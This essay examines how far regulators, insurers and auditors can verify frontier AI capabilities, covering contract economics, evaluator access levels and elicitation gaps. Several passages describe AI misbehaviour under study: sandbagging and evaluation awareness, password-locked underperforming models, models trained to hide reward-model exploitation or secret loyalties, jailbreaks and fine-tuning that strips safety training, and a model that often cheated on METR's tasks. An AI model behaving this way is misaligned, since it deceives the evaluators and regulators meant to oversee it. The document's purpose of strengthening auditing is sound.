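# The Observability Limit in Governing AI: What Governments, Markets and Auditors Cannot See

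## Why must an enforcer be able to see what it regulates?

Developers of the most capable AI systems have adopted policies, and lawmakers have begun to write rules, that depend on what a system can do. For example, a developer would have to guard a model more closely if it could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Such a rule works only if somebody can establish whether the model has that ability. The developer is usually best placed to know, but it also has to provide the extra safeguards if the model has it. The observability limit is that third parties can hold a developer to such a rule only so far as they can find out what the model can do. Third parties are those other than the developer and its customer who are meant to check or enforce the rule, such as regulators, insurers and auditors.

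### What a capability rule looks like

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of standard tests is no more than one year behind the best. It defines the class by capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability is more closely tied to risk. This is sensible, but it means that someone has to measure a model before anyone knows whether the rules for frontier models apply to it.

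Capability here means what a model can do under some achievable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. Propensity means what a model tends to do when left to act. Suppose a model refuses 99 out of 100 requests for working attack code but complies with one that is cleverly phrased. Its propensity to write attack code is low, but it still has the capability, so a patient attacker can get the code by trying repeatedly.

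Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to show the most it can do. They try different prompts, give the model tools and computing time, or train it further. Much of the effort goes into the harness (or scaffold), the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user could draw out.

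A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule or company policy requires stronger safeguards. It takes the form "if the model can do X, the developer must do Y". For example, X might be breaking into a defended corporate network without human help, and Y might be tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. To prove a breach, an inspector must establish both that the model can do X and that the developer has not done Y. The inspector can often check Y by ordinary means, such as reading access logs or interviewing security staff. But a missing safeguard breaks the rule only if the model has crossed the threshold, so an inspector who cannot establish X cannot prove a breach.

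Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six existing oversight arrangements and found that the US Food and Drug Administration already uses something similar to this kind of rule. The agency and the maker of an AI medical device can agree in advance on a range of later changes, so the agency need not review each one. Rost sees AI companies' responsible scaling policies, in which they set thresholds for themselves, as an attempt at something similar, except that no outsider enforces them.

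### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and the cost of checking

Economists studied the general problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (2005) describes asymmetric information as a situation in which one player knows something that another does not. The unknown may be a fact, such as an insurance applicant's health, which economists call hidden information, or conduct, such as how carefully the insured person drives, which they call hidden action. A capability rule involves both. The developer may privately know what the model can do, which is hidden information. How hard the developer looked for dangerous abilities and how well it guards the model are hidden actions.

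*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies hidden action, in which a principal (such as an owner) hires an agent (such as a manager) whose effort nobody else observes, and the result depends on both effort and luck. If the principal could observe the effort, a contract could punish the wrong choice, and the two could share risk optimally. When the principal sees only the result, the agent's pay has to vary with the result, luck included, and this arrangement is strictly worse than the first.

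His main theorem concerns extra evidence. Write a for the agent's action, x for the result and y for some further signal that both sides see, such as an inspector's report. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

because y then carries no news about the action beyond what x already gives. In every other case a contract that uses y can make both sides better off, however noisy y is. Holmstrom attaches the condition that the signal costs nothing to collect and use, and he notes that the theorem gives no measure of how much a signal is worth. For an AI regulator this is encouraging as far as it goes. A flawed capability test beats no test.

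Holmstrom remarks in passing that a monitor with some positive probability of catching any shirking, as in earlier work by Harris and Raviv, is practically equivalent to seeing the action outright. He adds that if a check reveals the action exactly and the contract allows high penalties, an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough to deter shirking. A capability test is somewhat similar. A model that carries out a task in front of an evaluator can plainly do it, but the chance that a test will produce such a result is uncertain. Holmstrom's argument also depends heavily on the penalty, which has to grow as the chance of a check shrinks.

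*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a contract in which one party learns how much it has earned and the other can find out only if somebody pays for an audit. Townsend proved that the agreed payment must be the same for all outcomes that nobody audits, because otherwise the informed party would always report whichever unaudited figure cost it least. He used this to explain why a bond pays a fixed sum unless the firm declares bankruptcy, and why insurance policies leave small losses uncovered. Applied to AI, the result means that a rule can treat more and less capable models differently only where somebody checks, since every developer would otherwise claim the lenient category.

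Townsend's model applies imperfectly to AI for two reasons. He assumes that an audit, once someone pays for it, reveals the truth without error, and no test of an AI model comes close to that. He also assumes that the informed party asks for the audit and gains by it, since the bankrupt firm pays less than it promised and the insured person collects on a claim. A developer gains nothing by announcing that its model has crossed a threshold. Lawmakers could reverse this incentive by applying the strict duties to every frontier model and relaxing them for a developer that shows its model falls short of the threshold. Developers would then want the audit, but they would have to prove that a model lacks an ability, which is what tests do worst.

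Contract theorists also distinguish between what the parties to a contract can observe and what a court can verify. A developer and its customer may both watch a model break into a test server and know exactly what it did, but a judge who was not there needs evidence that doesn't depend on either side's word. The two companies can renegotiate or part ways over what they saw, but a court can enforce only what it can verify.

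Sometimes the difficulty starts earlier, when the rule is written. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that sets up next to a coal mine and needs pure coal. Coal has too many potential impurities for a contract to specify purity in advance. If ash turns out to be the impurity that matters ten years later, the mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal. People who write lists of dangerous capabilities face the same problem. Contracts that depend on future events can work when outsiders can check whether those events have happened. Hart cites research by Kaplan and Strömberg on venture capital deals, in which control of a start-up may pass to the investor if earnings fall below a set figure. A capability threshold also depends on a future event, but outsiders have no equivalent of company accounts to check whether it has been crossed.

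### An inspection example

In *Crime and punishment*, an economic analysis of law enforcement, Becker (1968) treated both punishment and detection as public choices. The public sets the size of the punishment and influences the probability of catching the offender through its spending on police and courts. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, the expected punishment is the size of the punishment multiplied by the probability of being caught. FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives the example of an offence that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection. The right fine is $4,000, because the expected fine then equals the harm. The site traces this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

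As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer gains 10 by breaking a capability rule, perhaps by releasing a model early without the required safeguards, and the fine is 50. The developer expects to profit whenever the probability of detection times 50 is less than 10, so that probability has to reach 0.2 before the fine deters.

Now suppose that detection depends on three conditions. The evaluators must have enough access to run a proper test (probability 0.5), their elicitation must be good enough to bring out the capability (0.6), and the model must behave under test as it would in ordinary use (0.5). If these are independent, the probability of detection is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. The expected fine is 7.5, so the developer gains 2.5 on average by breaking the rule. The fine would have to exceed about 67 (10 ÷ 0.15) to remove that gain.

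| Illustrative case | Access | Elicitation | Normal behaviour under test | Detection | Fine needed | Does a fine of 50 deter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 67 | No |
| Full access | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 33 | Yes |
| Full access, perfect elicitation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 20 | Yes |
| Full access, perfect elicitation, model rarely behaves normally under test | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 100 | No |

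A large enough fine would make the rule work in every row, since the fine needed is 10 divided by the probability of detection, which is finite as long as that probability is above zero. But real fines are limited. A statute may cap them, and a company cannot pay more than it owns (Holmstrom's model similarly limits what an agent can lose). With the fine capped at 50, the regulator in the starting case has to spend more on detection. If it improved only elicitation, it would have to raise it from 0.6 to 0.8 just to reach the break-even point. In the last row, more spending on access and elicitation cannot improve detection any further, and the rule still fails. If breaking the rule is worth 60 instead of 10, a fine capped at 50 deters nobody even when detection is certain.

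Assuming that the three successes are independent simplifies the calculation, but an evaluator with better access will often be better at elicitation too. The probability of detection could be as high as 0.5 if the three successes coincided as often as possible, and as low as zero if they tended to exclude one another.

### Three ways of not seeing

An outsider may fail to see an AI system's capability because they lack access to the system, because their tests do not elicit the capability, or because the system behaves normally when tested. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

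The developer may know things about a system that outsiders do not. Rost's clearest case is COMPAS, a statistical model that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any trained reviewer could assess it, but trade-secret protection prevents them from doing so. Ordinary legal tools work here because a law can compel disclosure, punish false statements, or require the developer to give auditors access, which ranges from sending a model questions to examining its weights and the company's records.

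The developer may not know either. Brundage and colleagues distrust developers' assessments of their own systems partly because of the conflict of interest, and partly because developers have a limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of what they build. They add that the most capable systems are, other things equal, the least understood because they are new. Compelled disclosure does not help when the files do not contain the answer. Rost contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios. AI has no counterpart, since a test can show that a system has a capability but not that it lacks one. It can help to have people with different expertise do more testing, to repeat tests as harnesses improve, and to set thresholds that leave a margin for what the tests missed.

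Fines work poorly when a developer does not know its model has crossed a threshold, because the developer cannot weigh the penalty for crossing it. If the law punishes only knowing breaches, the developer has a reason not to test. A duty to test avoids that, but the inspector then has to judge how hard the developer tried, which is again Holmstrom's problem of hidden action.

The remaining possibility is that the model behaves differently when someone is watching. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Both can happen without the developer hiding anything, and the developer may be fooled too. Rost argues that disclosure fails here, because an evaluator with a model's weights and training logs may still be unable to determine what it will do in deployment. That seems right about documents but is probably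 too sweeping about access to the model itself, since someone with the weights can also examine the model's internal activity, or retrain it and test it again. Experiments will have to show whether this works. Evaluators could also try tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or monitor the model in deployment. A heavier fine does little except give the developer a reason to fund the research.

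Rost also describes arrangements whose problem is a lack of outside oversight. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in ways that outside observers saw as a weakening, no external body could object or demand a justification, and better tests would not have changed that. Rost offers these categories as hypotheses drawn from one analyst's reading of six cases.

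### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the observability limit thesis is that no third party can bind a developer to a rule about a capability that the third party cannot see. The weak form is that a rule becomes less binding as the chance of detection falls.

Townsend's result supports the strong form of the claim that an enforcer must see what it regulates, in the case where nobody checks at all. A rule then cannot distinguish one model from another, so in practice it no longer regulates capability. Holmstrom's theorem counts against extending the claim beyond that case, because an enforcer can use any signal that carries information.

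The inspection example illustrates the weak form with numbers. With a detection probability of 0.15 and a fine capped at 50, the expected fine is at most 7.5, so the rule deters only developers that stand to gain less than that from a breach. Doubling the detection probability raises the threshold to 15, and halving it lowers the threshold to 3.75. The developers the rule fails to deter are always those with the most to gain. If the largest gains come from racing ahead of competitors, these developers are likely to include the companies the rule was meant to restrain, those with the most capable models.

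One objection to the strong form is that an enforcer has other means. Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture, and attributes much of the Food and Drug Administration's strength to its power of recall. A law can also attach duties to things that are easier to see than capability, such as harm that has already happened or the computing power used in training. All of these can bind a developer, but rules based on past harm or computing power leave capability out. A shutdown order can still depend on capability, because the regulator needs a reason to issue it. If the reason is something the model can do, the regulator needs either a test that it trusts or a willingness to halt models on suspicion.

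## What are outside evaluators allowed to see of a model?

A test result means little unless the reader knows what the tester could do with the model. The inspection example used a single number (0.5) for the evaluators' chance of having enough access. In practice, access comes in several forms, and a developer can grant one while withholding another.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access to a model in terms taken mostly from software testing. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers that pass through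 the network as it processes an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and staff who can answer questions. It is separate from white-box access. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights but may know nothing about its training data.

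| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible | What is out of reach without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests, hand-written attacks, automated searches for inputs that get round safeguards | Direct evidence of how this particular model responds |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Firmer estimates from fewer samples | The exact likelihood of an answer that the model almost never gives |
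| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, further training | Attacks computed from gradients, study of internal activity, retraining | Abilities that appear only after retraining; internal evidence that an ability is absent |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, internal results, staff | Checks on the developer's methods, better-aimed tests | Whether the developer's own tests were sound; whether the test questions were in the training data |

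Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with grey-box access, who can read the model's output probabilities, can calculate that rate directly, but only for an answer they can write down in advance.

### Is it enough to query the model?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing cannot support a rigorous audit. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). They also cannot separate the model from the filters around it. If a request for attack code fails, they may not know whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request.

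Gradients make attacks stronger because the evaluator can calculate which change to a prompt will push the model towards a forbidden answer. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were private, by developing them on an open model first. Outsiders can therefore sometimes use white-box methods against a private model, but they need an open model that is similar enough. Fine-tuning can restore abilities that safety training has only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

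Casper and colleagues also hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can provide evidence that a model lacks a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to pander to its user. If a classifier that reads this activity cannot tell whether the user is liberal or conservative, the model is probably not tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This would partly answer Rost's complaint that a test can show that a system has a capability but not that it lacks one. However, the classifier may fail only because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and hard to scale up.

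Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask which kind of access is essential to an audit. They consider the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model itself. The same data or architecture can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor cannot tell from documents alone how the finished model will behave and must at least be able to query it. Cen and Alur compare querying the model to crash-testing a car. Querying also exposes few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on several developers' systems.

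Querying a model cannot show what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so Cen and Alur do not claim that it is always enough. Around 2017, for example, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts, which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting. They suggest planning an audit like a statistical test. The auditor sets a starting presumption and tolerable error rates, then works out what evidence the test needs and therefore what access it requires.

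The two papers disagree less than it might seem, because they address different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main case is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. These audits measure how a tool treats applicants on average, which queries can show well. A capability threshold concerns the most that a model can do for a determined user, and a sample of its ordinary answers is weak evidence of that. Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is reasonable for software that scores CVs, but it fails for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

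### How much access is appropriate?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap by separating model access, model information and evaluation time. They combine the three into access levels, each including everything in the level below.

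| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, chain of thought, filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities, filter responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct testing of the filters |
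| Model information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), available tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Methods behind the internal tests, tool configurations | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, design of the harness |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
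| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |
| Matching standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, so a developer that says it gave an evaluator "grey-box access" may or may not have allowed fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues' black-box level gives evaluators much more access than a customer's account, since customers cannot switch off the filters or use a version without refusal training.

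One form of access can partly make up for another. Evaluators who can see word probabilities, for example, need fewer samples for a precise estimate, which helps when time is short. But extra documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them, and a backdoor can be very hard to find from outputs even if the evaluator has the full training data.

The levels are based on a reading of the Code and of public information about company practice, and Charnock and colleagues say that both leave room for disagreement. They think frontier developers could reach AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

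### Does deeper access find more?

Researchers can test this with an auditing game, in which one group trains a known flaw into a model and others try to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic researchers ran earlier that year. The Anthropic team trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model.

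Games with human players are a weak way to measure the value of access. People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and auditors vary in skill, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out. With only four teams, a difference in results may come from the auditors' skill rather than their access.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team more access partway through the study. Their red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of three or four people had to find those two. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that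 weren't sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, and got two of the five right.

That score understates what training access achieved. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbagging models to full performance. Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so the blue team still struggled to tell which models were sandbagging. But a capability rule depends on what a model can do, so an inspector needs the recovered score more than they need to know which models were sandbagging.

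Training helped only when the example came from the same test, so for a dangerous task somebody has to supply a correct answer. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model arrives at by its own reasoning. The blue team also had more time with the models by the second phase, which may account for some of the improvement.

Researchers also use AI agents as auditors. An agent can repeat an investigation many times without remembering the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings that the target model then continued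 as raw text outside the chat format.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another, and one tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut it to 22.3% overall. These results seem to favour black-box testing, but the agent needed to be able to make the model continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. A developer would have to choose to grant that form of black-box access.

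Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, explain when internal tools can help at all. Let D be the evaluator's record of queries and answers, V the model's own explanation of its answers, and W the output of an internal tool. Let X be a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Write Acc* for the best achievable accuracy in predicting Y. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

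where I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If questioning has already brought out the model's rule, an internal tool adds nothing. Holmstrom's condition for a worthless signal has the same logic.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether tools that examine a model's internals predict its behavior better than prompting does. They used 720 copies of a small open model, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule. Some copies explained their rule honestly, some falsely and some not at all. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. When the explanations were honest, prompting worked at least as well as every internal tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, while the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

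The usefulness of internal tools also depends on the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use. All three internal tools helped an AI auditor find racial bias, but one of them lowered the auditor's recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

These 2026 experiments planted particular behaviours in open models and asked the auditor to identify them, so they are better evidence about propensity than about capability. Tools for reading a model's internals may also improve. For now, experiments give stronger support for letting evaluators retrain a model than for letting them read its internals. Retraining recovered the hidden abilities in Taylor and colleagues' game.

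### What evaluators have received

METR, which tests how well frontier models work on their own, has published several accounts of its access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably had its safeguards removed. OpenAI also provided the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This comes close to AL1 on model access.

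Even so, METR could not get a firm measurement. It tried to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, and the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

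OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside evaluators of GPT-5 had access to early checkpoints, selected internal results and models with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the chain of thought directly. By default, however, OpenAI gives assessors models that are ready for public use or intended for it, and gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it.

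A version without refusals lets evaluators test for dangerous skills that the public version would decline to show. The chain of thought can help them distinguish refusal or deliberate underperformance from inability. An early checkpoint gives evaluators more time but may differ from the model that the company releases. Testing the final checkpoint avoids that problem, but it may arrive only shortly before release.

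Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had little time to test models. Evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week. The Code treats 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build a harness suited to the model or rerun failed tests. The time allowed for these evaluations fell well short of AL1, which Charnock and colleagues label "best practice". They found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

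Access can also be useless without the resources to use it. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it estimated the worst that a malicious user might do by retraining the models to be as dangerous as it could make them. It asked outsiders only to review this work, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the computing infrastructure and expertise to repeat it. METR was among those who gave advice, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Such reviewers can catch a poor method, but they have to rely on the developer to run the experiments.

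Some evaluators have received more outside-the-box access than the access levels might suggest. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. METR also received non-public evidence, the draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns another Anthropic risk report.

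These arrangements depend on the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. It carried out the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. Without a partnership, METR can test a model only after its release.

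Evaluators with more access to a model may face tighter limits on what they can publish. OpenAI's sample contract terms class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before an assessor publishes anything about them. METR accepted such a review for GPT-5.6 Sol, understood that it covered only confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Contract theorists distinguish between observing a fact and verifying it, and the distinction applies here because an evaluator may learn that a model is dangerous without being free to tell a regulator or the public.

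### Why developers hold back

Developers worry first about theft and leaks. A competitor or hostile state that obtained the weights would have the model without paying to train it. Smaller disclosures can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used a model's word probabilities to work out details of its architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

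Some information is dangerous in itself. An evaluator who stress-tests the safeguards will learn how to get round them, and a version of the model that does not refuse requests would help a criminal as readily as a tester. Companies have to find staff to supervise the work, and a long evaluation can delay a release. They may also fear embarrassment if testers make alarming behaviour public.

Casper and colleagues accept that deeper audits raise the risk of leaks, but they argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce it to about the level of common existing practices. They add that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. Without a legal requirement, they argue, developers have strong incentives to limit access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI law, Google told the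 EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Evaluators can do much of this work without taking a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an interface that lets evaluators run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but not copy the weights. Evaluators could also write their tests on a mock model they have full access to, then submit them to run on the real one. Even if the weights can't be copied, an outsider might be able to reconstruct them from some combinations of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides whether the objection is fair.

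Evaluators have more freedom when they work on site, using the full model in a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency also works on site, sending more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Some AI developers began trying embedded evaluators in late 2026. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of what each visitor opened can reduce the remaining risk of leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Developers could also give access in stages, starting with queries for a minor update and adding fine-tuning, then activations, for models whose abilities have jumped.

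Secure rooms and interfaces address much of the concern about theft, but they do little to relieve time pressure. Staff must set them up and supervise them, and evaluators generally need longer to use deeper access. A company rushing to release a model could give an evaluator every file but too few days to examine them.

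## How much capability do tests miss when the model is not hiding anything?

An evaluator may publish a score far below what a model can do, even if the evaluator has all the access it wants and the model does its best on every task and doesn't react to being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day. The model was the same both times, and most of the difference came from the software around it.

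### Why a score is a lower bound

Because capability depends on the best achievable conditions, it is a maximum. Let E be all the set-ups that a determined user could try, where a set-up is one combination of prompt, harness, computing budget, number of attempts and further training. Let s(e) be the model's success rate on a task with set-up e. Its capability on that task is the highest value of s(e) anywhere in E. An evaluator has time for only some of these set-ups, T, and reports the best result among them. Since every set-up in T is also in E,

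max over T of s(e) ≤ max over E of s(e).

The elicitation gap is the right-hand side minus the left. More testing can narrow the gap but cannot show that it has closed, because nobody can list everything in E, and E grows whenever someone invents a better tool. A test can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold but, as Rost noted, not that it hasn't.

OpenAI sets its own capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It aims to test with the best harness available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but it still regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", in a passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

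The inequality holds only if the evaluator scores the test correctly. A lucky guess or undetected cheating can push a score above the model's real ability. The test may also be easier than the job it is meant to represent. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can train on any task specified precisely enough to serve as a benchmark, so benchmarks can overestimate a model's ability as well as underestimate it.

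*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the set-up describes only a testing configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR, which found that on certain tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. Newer measurements show roughly how much each part of the set-up contributes.

### Prompt and harness

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. OpenAI released Astra with ten new results in mathematics. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that Claude Fable, a model already on sale, had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, working alone from a generic prompt with no internet access. If so, any customer could have had those results earlier by asking. However, Alpöge works for a competitor of OpenAI, and he knew which problems had solutions,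 which is a large hint. Nobody seems to have published a like-for-like comparison.

The evidence on harnesses is much firmer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary.

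| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gain from the adapter (points) | Saving in cost with the adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | about $9,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | about $22,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | about $29,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | about $17,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | about $26,000 |

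The two headline scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. When both runs used the "high" setting, the adapter raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9%. With reasoning switched off, the adapter run still scored 96.7%, well above the best Standard result. Every adapter run also cost less than the Standard run at the same setting. Evaluators cannot assume that turning a setting up will help, since Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

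In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same kind of change for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that came before Astra. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness.

ARC Prize reports both scores because it wants to compare companies' models on equal terms and to see what each model can do with its maker's tools. Capability thresholds concern what a user could achieve, so 99.9% is the relevant score. An outside evaluator with only a neutral harness would have reported 62.7% in good faith. These results suggest that help such as the harness guide OpenAI gave METR for the Sol evaluation can matter a great deal.

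### Compute and repeated attempts

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that a model may use on a task. The cap keeps tests affordable and comparable. Older models tended to get stuck early, so the cap had little effect on accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this changed with models released from November 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only when AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

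In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, a 60% success rate would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens. AISI's runs at the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so a 2.4-billion-token run might cost between $500 and $3,000. A serious attacker could afford that for one target, but an evaluator would have to pay it several times for each of many tasks.

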